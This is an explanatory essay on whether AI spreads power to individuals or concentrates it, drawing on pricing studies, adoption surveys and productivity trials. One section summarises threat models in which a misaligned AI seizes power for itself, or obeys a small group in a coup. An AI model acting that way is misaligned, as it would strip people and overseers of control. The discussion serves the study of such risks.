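# Does AI spread power to individuals or centralise it under one superintelligence?

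## What would it mean for AI to spread power or to centralise it?

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it will spread power or centralise it. Some think it spreads power because it lets almost anyone do things that once took an organisation. Others think one superintelligent machine, or the few people who direct it, could end up controlling everything.

### The basic terms

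Most people meet AI through a chatbot, a program that answers requests in ordinary language. The chatbot runs on a model, which is a very large collection of numbers called parameters or weights. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers until the model produces useful text, code or images. A company can also sell access to its model through an API (application programming interface), which lets outside software send requests to the model while it stays on the company's computers. A bank's help desk, for example, may run on a model that the bank has no copy of. Alternatively, the company can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run without the company's permission.

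In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) place these options on a range, from models so closed that only a select group of developers may know they exist to systems whose every part the public can download. A model does not always stay where its developer places it on this range. Meta, the owner of Facebook, at first gave the weights of its LLaMA language model only to academics and others it approved case by case, but a week later the weights leaked and anyone could get them.

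A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, released or not. Since laboratories can hold models back, the best AI that exists may be more capable than the best AI the public can use. The lag is the time between one group reaching a level of capability and another group reaching it. Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI, which in practice means specialised chips in large data centres.

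Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many forecasts of it rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does research that produces better AI, which in turn does better research. People's views on AI and power are closely linked to how soon they expect superintelligence. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes two schools. One expects a change on the scale of the industrial revolution and feels that something so important to prosperity belongs to all humanity. The other thinks a machine able to destroy the world may be less than three years away and is appalled that anyone is building it.

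The term "singleton" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligence, and even a moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself. A singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one, but he called the question open.

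### Access, control and relative power

Access means being able to use an AI system, whoever owns it, while control means being able to decide what the system does, who may use it and whether it keeps running. A chatbot subscriber has plenty of access but almost no control, since the company can change the model's behaviour overnight, raise the price or close the account. Someone who downloads an open-weight model controls that copy, but the maker still decides whether the next model will be downloadable.

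In *Our principles*, Sam Altman (2026), head of ChatGPT developer OpenAI, promises to give everyone access to AI. He adds, as a separate requirement, that democratic processes and not only AI laboratories should settle the key decisions about it. Of these, the promise of access is easier for OpenAI to keep while staying in charge. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that his alternative to concentration does not include competing providers, so OpenAI could remain a central supplier and still present itself as a force for decentralisation.

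The word "democratisation" obscures the same gap. Seger and colleagues found that AI companies use it to mean at least four things: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, a wider share of its profits, and a wider say in how it is governed. These can conflict. An AI tool for discovering drugs greatly benefits a fairly small group of researchers, and a malicious user could use it to find new toxins. If the public chose to license only certain researchers to use the tool, ordinary people would gain control over it but lose access to it, though they might still get the medicines.

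Relative power is what one party can achieve compared with what others can achieve against it. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, draw on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". Because others can resist, an actor can gain capability without gaining power. Cotra (2026) gives an analogy in *Could a company overpower nations?*: the police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. If the police get their first car a year after bank robbers do, they can travel much faster than before, but they are at best as able to catch the robbers as they were when neither side had cars.

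AI can make people more productive while leaving them weaker relative to an AI laboratory. Suppose that a user produces 1 unit of useful work a day and a laboratory produces 10. Both then adopt AI. The user, with an ordinary subscription, now produces 2 units, while the laboratory, with better models and far more compute to run them on, produces 1,000. The user's output has doubled and nobody has taken anything away, but the laboratory now produces 500 times as much as the user, up from 10 times. The doubling is what matters if the user is translating letters or learning statistics. The ratio matters when the user is up against the laboratory, for example when suing it, bidding against it for a contract or campaigning against a law it wants. By that measure, the user's position is fifty times worse.

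The number of users also matters. A thousand users who could pool their work without loss (a generous assumption, since organising a thousand people is hard) would out-produce the laboratory by 100 to 1 before AI and by 2 to 1 afterwards. If the laboratory's output passed 2,000 units, it would exceed that of all the users together, and the laboratory would be close to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals combined. *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (Dickens, 2026) proposes a plan for sharing AI that is designed to prevent such a lead. The plan requires each new generation to improve so little on the last that a developer who kept it back could not defeat all the previous generation's AIs combined. Even if everyone had excellent access to AI, the balance of power would still depend on the size of the leader's lead.

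### Three outcomes

Who ends up with control, and whether anyone can challenge them, separates three outcomes.

| Outcome | Who holds control | What access could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed | Many people and organisations hold AI power that others cannot easily override | Wide, and hard for any one party to cut off |
| Few-controller | A small group of people, such as company or state leaders, directs the AI that matters | Anything from none at all to a subscription for everyone, on the group's terms |
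| Single-superintelligence | One AI system holds control, on someone's behalf or on its own | Whatever the system, or those it acts for, permits |

Power can be distributed without being equal. It is very unequal today, but nobody holds enough of it to override everyone else. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* reports that the three richest men together own more than $1 trillion, while nearly six billion people cannot vote in a free and fair election where they live. Yet no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1% of it.

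People usually debate two outcomes and leave out a third, but they don't all leave out the same one. Altman writes that either a handful of companies will hold power by using and controlling superintelligence, or people will hold it in a decentralised way. This omits an AI system that nobody controls. The more familiar choice is between a world where everyone has a personal AI and one where a machine takes over, which omits control by a few. That outcome is easy to overlook because somebody who counts users will see millions of them and call it decentralised, while somebody watching for a rogue machine will see AI that obeys its owners and conclude that the danger has passed.

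The two kinds of centralisation are only a small step apart, as a comparison in *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) shows. In both of its scenarios, humanity develops superhuman AI and that AI seizes power. In one, the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and it seizes power for itself. In the other, a small group controls the AI and it seizes power for them. Solving the technical problem of making AI do what its controllers want would remove the first danger but not the second, and might make the second worse, because a coup needs AI that obeys. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026) assumes that this problem is solved and that superintelligence arrives this century, and on those assumptions estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The figure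 mixes gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so it shows little more than that one careful person takes control by a small group seriously.

Power can also centralise without anyone seizing it. Stead and Hobbs include the case of a developer that makes its AI widely available and captures almost all of the economic benefit because of how the market works, even though nobody loses access.

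The single-superintelligence outcome also has supporters, or at least people resigned to it. The word "handoverism" came into use in 2026 for the belief that humanity should hand control of its future to an all-powerful AI. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who did not prefer that outcome but could see no other once superintelligence exists. The leaders of the laboratories mostly disown the idea. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, rejected it in late November 2026, but *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) disputes his sincerity. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that every plan for avoiding a handover is at least as bad as a handover, except not building superintelligent AI.

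An AI that rules on behalf of a president is a borderline case. It belongs with the few-controller outcome as long as the president can still redirect it or switch it off, and with the single-superintelligence outcome after that. Dickens distinguishes between many people each having AI and one AI that everybody votes on how to direct. The latter may be democratic, but it does not count as distributed here, because a majority decides for everyone and a minority has no system of its own to fall back on. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Decides?*, lists five answers to the question of who decides: one AI, a few laboratories, one national government, two governments that strike a deal, or billions of people. The middle three are all versions of the few-controller outcome. Of the 14 essays and statements that Parekh compared, 12 assumed in some form that a handful would decide.

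### A short history of the question

George Orwell raised this question about the atomic bomb in *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in *Tribune* on 19 October 1945. He complained that newspapers had hardly asked how difficult the bomb was to make. He argued that, with some exceptions, an age tends towards despotism when its main weapon is expensive or hard to produce, but when the weapon is "cheap and simple, the common people have a chance". He classed tanks, battleships and bombing planes as despotic weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. Almost any country could produce a musket, and Orwell credited it with making the American and French revolutions possible. By 1939 only five states could wage war on a grand scale, and by 1945 only three. An atomic bomb that took an enormous industrial effort to build would concentrate power further.

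Orwell thought that a bomb as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have ended the centralised police state or "plunged us back into barbarism".

Applied to AI, the rule gives different answers for training a model and for using one. Training a frontier model takes the kind of industrial plant that Orwell associated with despotism, while using one takes only a phone. Orwell's examples did not have this split, because anyone who got hold of a rifle had the whole weapon and could keep firing it whatever the manufacturer later decided. A provider can turn off a model behind an API. A downloaded model is more like the rifle, though its owner still depends on another developer to train a better one.

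Computers have already shifted between centralising power and spreading it. According to the Computer History Museum's *IBM System/360*, IBM held about two-thirds of the American computer market in 1961 and spent $5 billion, twice its 1962 revenue, developing the family of mainframes (large central machines that organisations bought and shared) that it announced in 1964. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* describes how many on the left hated these machines as part of the military-industrial complex, while a group of Californian "hardware hackers" believed that computers could liberate people if they became small and cheap.

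They soon did. In January 1975 the magazine *Popular Electronics* put the Altair 8800, a computer kit, on its cover. The Computer History Museum's *Altair 8800 microcomputer* lists its price as $397. It had 256 bytes of memory, and its first owners entered programs with switches on the front panel. More than 5,000 sold in the first year, mostly to hobbyists, according to the museum's *Altair 8800*. *Microcomputers* (2025) says that anyone with the skill to assemble electronics could now have the power of a minicomputer at home. Bill Gates and Paul Allen started Microsoft by writing a version of the BASIC programming language for the Altair. Microsoft came to dominate personal computer software, so millions of people owned their computers but depended on one company for the software that ran on them.

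Cloud services then moved much of the computing back to the centre. Customers still have a laptop or phone, but they rent storage and processing in a provider's data centre. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, and that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced chips. *All Watched Over* compares today's AI to the mainframes of the 1960s, describing it as large, expensive and increasingly military, but notes that AI systems have been getting bigger, whereas computers got smaller in the 1970s. The essay treats centralisation as the likely default, but one that people and legislators can refuse.

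The best-known slogan on the subject comes from Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir. In a public conversation with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman at Stanford on 31 January 2018, Thiel said that "crypto is libertarian and AI is communist", as reported in Stanford News' *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics* (2018). In a fuller version from CTOvision, he first says "Crypto is decentralizing, AI is centralizing", then offers the political labels as a more ideological way to frame it.

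Thiel's slogan, which dates from almost five years before ChatGPT, was mainly about surveillance. It concerns what a state or company can learn about people more than what people can do with a model of their own. In *Peter Thiel On The Rise Of The Machines*, an interview with the broadcaster Hugh Hewitt (2023), he explained the remark by calling AI a technology to centralise and monitor data, and gave China as the example. He added that technology is in some ways neutral and depends on how humans use it.

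In a 2019 talk, which Mind Matters' *Peter Thiel* transcribes in part, Thiel recalled that people in 1969 expected a few large computers to run everything, that by 1999 they expected the internet to break power up, and that by 2019 they expected centralisation again. He said both earlier predictions had been wrong and recommended betting on another swing towards decentralisation, so he was not forecasting permanent centralisation.

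## How do chatbots, APIs and downloadable models put AI in many hands?

AI reaches many people because a developer pays to train a model once and can then sell its use many times. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) puts the cost of a frontier training run at hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished model does not wear out, so one trained in 2024 works as well today as it did on release. Each answer still costs money because it uses time on expensive chips. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that a company cannot spread this cost over its users as it can the cost of training, but that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly.

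### Why one more user costs so little

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a training run and 1.2 billion people use the model each week. Training then costs 83 cents per user. If each person sends 100 requests a week and each request costs a tenth of a cent to answer, that adds $5.20 over a year, for a total of about $6 per user. If one user in twelve pays $20 a month, that subscriber brings in $240 a year, while the subscriber and the eleven people who pay nothing cost the company about $72. This leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the next model, but it shows how a company could afford to give a chatbot away.

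With one million users, the same training run would cost $1,000 per user. Spreading the cost over many users makes AI cheap to use, but it also gives an advantage to the sellers who already have the most users.

Competition passes the savings on to customers. Zhang and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer, where a buyer can switch models by changing one string of text. The typical frontier model there loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and about 96% within a year. Newer models from other firms take about four-fifths of the lost share. The model's revenue in dollars falls much less because the whole market grows about twelvefold over the same year, but a company that stops training new models soon becomes irrelevant. The company in the example above might therefore need another $1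 billion for training every year. That is still less than a dollar per user, but it is a lot for a newcomer with no users.

OpenRouter's customers are unusually ready to switch models. The marketplace's data don't cover large companies with negotiated contracts or people who use a developer's own chatbot.

Sellers also respond to each other's prices. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 in early July 2026, and the cheapest, Luna, cost a fifth as much as the best, Sol. Many businesses were turning to cheaper models at the time, including open ones from China. Later that month, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%.

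### The three channels

A chatbot user gets a finished product. The company runs the model, designs the app and adds features such as web search and memory of past conversations. The basic version is usually free, and ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month. The user only has to type or speak, in almost any major language. People use chatbots to produce letters, lesson plans, spreadsheets and simple programs, within limits the company sets.

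An API customer gets replies that other software can use. The provider charges by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. At launch, Luna cost $1 per million tokens sent and $6 per million received, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). A shop whose website answered 1,000 customer questions a day, with 1,000 tokens sent and 500 received each time, would have paid about $4 a day at launch and 80 cents after the price cut. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found prices ranging from 1 cent to $150 per million input tokens across models. Setting this up takes some programming, though a chatbot can now write much of the code. The customer can build a product for thousands of people without owning a model or a data centre. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026.

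Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets their own copy, normally for free, but has to supply the hardware and electricity. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes and can run on a good laptop. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes and needs a server full of data-centre chips. Installing a small model takes a little technical confidence, while running a large one for many users requires engineers. Users can retrain a downloaded model on private data, run it without an internet connection and build things without a provider's approval.

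People can also benefit from open weights without downloading anything. Any cloud company can host an open model and sell access to it, so Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (*The Price of Progress*, 2025) expect its price to stay close to the cost of the chips. They compared models on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. As of November 2025, open models offered much of the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models got most of the top scores. Developers selling closed mid-range models have to compete with the companies hosting open ones.

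### How many people use AI

About 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week in early December 2026, and more than 100 million accounts paid for it, roughly one for every twelve users. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, warns against comparing the 100 million with the 50 million subscribers OpenAI reported in February, because the earlier count left out business plans. The Chinese outlet DoNews, in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, separately lists more than 9 million paying business users for February. Including them in February's total lowers the growth in paying users over nine months from 100% to about 70%.

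Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use generative AI of any kind across 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). Worldwide, an estimated 18.8% used it in the second quarter of 2026, or about a billion people, according to *微软报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng). The share was more than 70% in the United Arab Emirates and 64% in Singapore, but only 33% in the United States, which ranked 21st. It averaged 28.8% in the richer countries of the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, and the gap had widened since the previous quarter.

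AI has spread very fast, but four in five working-age people still do not use it. Price is only part of the reason. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* attributes low use partly to weak electricity supply, poor connectivity and a shortage of skills.

### How fast prices have fallen

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a model called Luna could do so for about $0.0004. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, perhaps because its developer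 can charge a premium until rivals catch up.

An earlier study by Epoch AI, the research group that published Roodman and Bye's article, found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. In its data, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By February 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly higher on a test of general knowledge and cost 18 cents per million tokens.

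Other methods show smaller price declines. Gundlach and colleagues also measured the cost of running whole benchmarks, which accounts for newer models using more tokens per question, and found that it fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute about threefold of this to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Zhang and colleagues estimate that quality-adjusted prices fall by about 70% a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a whole-market price index like those statistical agencies use for computers and found a fall of about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026.

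| Study | What it tracks | What $1 of AI costs a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a fixed benchmark score | 8 cents |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run at a fixed score, among the best-value models | 10 to 20 cents |
| Zhang and colleagues | Price of AI use, adjusted for quality | 30 cents |
| Zhu | Listed prices across the market, adjusted for capability | 60 cents (plausible range 41 to 90) |

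The studies disagree mostly because they describe different buyers. Buyers who need a fixed level of performance and always switch to the cheapest seller get roughly the 13-fold fall, but those who keep using the same model save very little, because developers rarely cut the price of an existing model. Zhu found, as did Zhang and colleagues, that nearly all of the improvement comes from new models that do more for a similar price. Zhu also found no fall between January and July 2026, and could not establish that the cost of a completed task had fallen, though the data on tasks were limited.

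The best AI available is getting more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the frontier models of the day on a benchmark cost 3 to 18 times more each year, because the best models were bigger and did more reasoning before they answered. This rising cost matters most where relative power counts, as when two firms face each other in court.

Some of the fall in prices may not last. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr asks how much of it reflects investors covering AI companies' losses. If much of it does, prices could rise again when those investors want their money back.

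### The case that AI spreads power

New technologies tend to reach governments and armies first, then companies, then everyone else. In *Power to the people*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, argues that language models reversed this order. When he wrote it in April 2025, ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users. He thought ordinary people were getting most of the benefit, and he gave three reasons why organisations were getting less.

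One reason is that language models could help with almost any subject, but their answers were shallow and sometimes wrong. An organisation already employs lawyers, programmers and analysts, so a model helps it do slightly better what it could already do. An individual is usually an expert in one subject at most, so a model gives them passable skills in all the others. Organisations also have harder problems, involving old software, security rules and regulators, and somebody can lose their job over an error. Finally, office politics, retraining and bureaucracy make organisations slow to change.

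Karpathy wrote that Bill Gates talked to the same GPT-4o as everyone else at the time, but that "the moment money can buy dramatically better ChatGPT, things change". Large organisations could then buy more intelligence than individuals, and rich families more than poor ones. He expected bigger models, longer thinking time and many copies working together to widen the gap between what the rich and the poor could buy. He expected distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, to narrow it.

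That condition is now at least partly met. Even in 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to get its best result from o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. If Sol's price stayed the same when OpenAI cut Luna's in July 2026, Sol became 25 times as expensive as Luna. Paying more does not always get much better results. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* compares Luna at its launch price with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship from eleven weeks earlier, which cost five times as much. Luna did better on 9 of 23 benchmarks, but on a test of recalling details from long documents it scored 41% and GPT-5.5 scored 82%. A buyer with a large budget can also run thousands of copies of a model at once, which a household cannot.

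The obstacles Karpathy saw for organisations are also likely to shrink. Firms can retrain staff, and they can trust models with more work as the models make fewer mistakes. By mid-2026, OpenAI counted more than two million business customers, and AI agents, which carry out tasks and check the results themselves, were already increasing businesses' demand for computing power. Karpathy's essay describes well who benefited first, but who will benefit most in the end is still uncertain.

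Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, observes in *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic* that many groups have built strong models with similar capabilities and that none has a huge lead. He therefore expects a balance of power between many combinations of people and AI. He calls AI decentralising because there are many AI companies, small teams can do much more with AI, and good open models keep coming.

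Srinivasan also thinks AI has limits that would stop any one system from taking over. It costs money to run, it cannot break sound cryptography or predict chaotic systems, and it needs people to give it instructions and check its work. He concedes that some of these limits may be overcome. Running AI is already getting cheaper, which puts it in more hands but also weakens cost as a limit on any one system. If AI amplifies its user's abilities, as he argues, skilled people will gain more from it than others.

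Having many AIs does not necessarily give individuals power. In the December 2023 Cognitive Revolution interview *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, Srinivasan said that civilisations might eventually each fund their own central AI, which would coordinate the people around it. A person living in one of these civilisations might have no more say than under a single AI that ruled the world. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, disagreed with him mainly about how independent AI would become. Srinivasan thought that AI would need human help for a long time, whereas Labenz saw a significant chance that AI systems would become independent enough to drive world history themselves.

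OpenAI sells AI and argues for wide access to it. Its April 2026 principles contrast power held by people with superintelligence held by a few companies. In them, Altman defends OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power, its data centres around the world and its push to own more of its supply chain as ways to make AI cheap enough for everyone. He qualifies this promise of access by saying that OpenAI may at times have to give up "some empowerment for more resilience".

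Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, go further and promise everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They say a future with widely distributed power is safer, and compare AI to electricity reaching an American farm town in the 1920s. The comparison is apt, but it also fits a less decentralised future, because the utility company kept the power station that ran families' lights and refrigerators. They also expect that by March 2028 AI may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's own research, and OpenAI, not its subscribers, would direct that work.

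### From wide use to wide power

The decentralisers' main inference is that AI is cheap and widely sold, so most people will use it, and that because it lets them do more, power will spread. The evidence for cheap and wide use is strong, even if billions of people are not yet included. To get from there to wide power, the argument needs four more premises:

1. The models that people can use are close to the best in existence. A capability that costs a thirteenth of last year's price is a bargain, but it may not help against an opponent who has something much better.
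2. Money does not buy too large an advantage. Two people with the same model are not evenly matched if one can afford a single copy and the other can afford a million.
3. People have what they need to turn AI's help into results. A chatbot can draft a legal claim, but the user still needs the court fee, the time to pursue the case and a court that will hear it.
4. Users can keep their access, or replace it if a provider takes it away. This depends on how many independent providers there are and how easy it is to leave one.

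Zhang and colleagues count 41 developers in their data, but the ten best-selling model versions took 88% of paid revenue in a typical week. Switching providers is also harder for a chatbot user than for a programmer on OpenRouter. Alex Komoroske, a software entrepreneur writing in Cosmos Institute's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, worries that ChatGPT's memories of its users will tie them to OpenAI. He accepts that models may be so expensive that only a few companies can build them, but he wants people to own the record of their conversations and preferences and be able to take it to another provider.

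## What do individuals and small organisations gain from access?

AI helps some people a great deal, makes little difference to others and has left a few worse off. Researchers have measured this by giving AI to some workers or business owners and not others, and by comparing firms that pay for it with firms that don't.

### Experiments on workers and business owners

In the best-known early study, the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,179 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents with and without it. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour on average. According to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), newer and less skilled agents benefited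 most, and the assistant did little for the most skilled.

This is probably because the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents. A new agent might take months to learn how an experienced colleague handles a failed payment. The assistant shows the colleague's approach on screen as a suggestion, which helps the new agent but not the colleague, who already knew it.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a newer field experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, found signs that AI can disrupt the work of the best customer service agents. A gap between workers can therefore narrow because weaker workers improve or because stronger ones slow down, and workers become more capable only in the first case.

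Running a business is more open-ended than customer support, where somebody in the company usually knows a good answer already. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, giving a randomly chosen group of them a business assistant built on GPT-4. The published version reports no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. Entrepreneurs who had been doing badly before the experiment did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

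Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Suppose the assistant tells two café owners to cut prices, advertise and open earlier. One cuts prices and loses money on every cup. The other knows that her customers pass by on their way to work, so she opens earlier and ignores the rest. Both have access to the same model, but the owner who already understands her business gets more out of it.

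Software developers have had some of the most capable AI tools, and METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, has run two trials of developers using them. In the first, between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, so people's reports of how much AI helps them are poor evidence.

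METR's follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut working time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% increase in working time, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

METR thinks the true gain is larger, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those it surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

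A trial could miss a large saving if developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most. For example, a developer might have eight 5-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and two 20-hour tasks that take 2 hours each with AI. AI would cut the total from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45%, but if the developer submitted only the 5-hour tasks, the trial would show no saving. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some of the keenest AI users. It calls its data very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, and it was redesigning the study in early 2026.

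Karpathy argued that AI helps people most outside their own speciality. METR's first trial fits that claim, since experts working on familiar code got slower with AI. The Kenyan results fit less well. Struggling entrepreneurs most lacked business skills, and an adviser available at any hour did not make up for that.

### Are small firms gaining on large ones?

In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra, Altman predicted "the greatest boom in people starting smaller businesses than we have ever seen". He also conceded that the boom would take longer to arrive than he had once believed (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*).

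Americans filed 501,609 applications to start businesses in October 2026, after seasonal adjustment, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release*. That was 6% fewer than in September, but Duprey (2026), in *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*, notes that it was the seventh month in a row above half a million. Duprey suggests that AI may explain the run, but applications first jumped in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out.

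The Census Bureau expects only about one in 18 of October's applications to produce a business with a payroll within a year, or 27,867 in total. This could support Altman's prediction if AI lets founders manage without employees. But it could also mean that many applicants are registering a sideline that will never earn much, and the number of applications would be the same either way.

Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. The Census Bureau surveys employers every two weeks, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages the six surveys up to early October 2026.

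| Number of employees | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% |
| 20 to 49 | 23.8% |
| 10 to 19 | 22.1% |
| 5 to 9 | 21.1% |
| 1 to 4 | 23.3% |

The longer trend is hard to follow because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and it now asks about any business function. Under the old question, the gap in AI use between the highest and lowest groups grew from about 2 percentage points in late 2023 to about 6 in September 2025.

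The table probably exaggerates large firms' lead. A firm counts as a user if even one employee uses AI, and a firm with more employees is more likely to have one who does. If each worker had a 5% chance of using AI, independently of the others, about 19% of four-person firms and nearly all 250-person firms would have at least one user. Use per worker could therefore differ much less than the table suggests, or even be higher in small firms.

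The survey also leaves out people who work alone, who should be the clearest examples of AI replacing a team. The JPMorganChase Institute, the bank's research arm, has data on them from its customers' payments. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more*, reports that 15.3% of one-person businesses were paying for AI in December 2025, compared with 26.1% of small businesses with employees. JPMorganChase finds that employers are ahead whatever their revenue, so lower revenue alone doesn't explain the gap. However, payment data miss people who use only free chatbots, and people who work alone may be especially likely to do that.

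New firms are adopting AI much faster than older firms did. Of the businesses founded in 2025, 6.5% were paying for AI in their first month, and 10% were paying for it within about six months. Businesses founded in 2019 took more than six years to reach 10%.

The Institute also studied revenue, using data from about 124,000 small businesses. Those that paid for AI month after month took in about $47,000 more in their first year with AI than those that only tried it. That is about 4% of the $1.2 million the average regular user had taken in the year before. Their expenses rose by about $31,000, and profit margins hardly changed. Regular AI use seems to have been associated more with growth than with efficiency.

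This was not an experiment, so AI may not have caused all of the growth. A firm that is winning customers has more reason to keep paying for software than one that is losing them. The gains also varied with the age of the firm. Among regular users in months 13 to 18, firms up to three years old were 6.1% ahead of their comparison group, and those aged four to seven were 7.3% ahead. Firms aged eight or more showed no statistically significant gain at any point.

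Lichtenberg compares this to the arrival of electric power in factories, as described by the economic historian Paul David. Owners who only replaced the steam engine with an electric dynamo gained little. The gains went to owners who rebuilt their factories with a small motor on each machine, and American manufacturing productivity did not rise sharply until about four decades after the first power stations opened. Chi Mac, who co-wrote the Institute's report, thinks established processes may hold older firms back in the same way, but this cannot be tested with the data.

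If she is right, new firms may have a real chance against older rivals, including large ones. However, the Institute compared small businesses with other small businesses, so its results do not show whether any of them gained on a large company.

Revenue per employee at small and large firms would be a better guide. Suppose a three-person firm earns $150,000 per employee and a large competitor earns $300,000. After both adopt AI, the small firm earns $200,000 per employee and the large one $450,000. The small firm's figure rises by a third but falls from half of its competitor's to 44%. Neither the Census figures nor the Institute's results include this comparison, so Altman's boom could be coming without small firms catching up.

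A boom in small businesses would spread business ownership more widely, but it would not determine who controls AI. A million new firms could all rent their models from the same few companies.

### One person doing a team's work

Averages can hide what the most skilled users achieve. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner rewrote Bun, a popular set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs, in 11 days. He translated about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). He thinks this would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year, and says his team would never have done it by hand.

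Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude, Anthropic's AI, how to translate common patterns in the code. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the busiest times, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote code and at least two others checked it for mistakes without seeing the first copy's reasoning. When the same kind of mistake kept appearing, Sumner changed the instructions instead of fixing each case himself.

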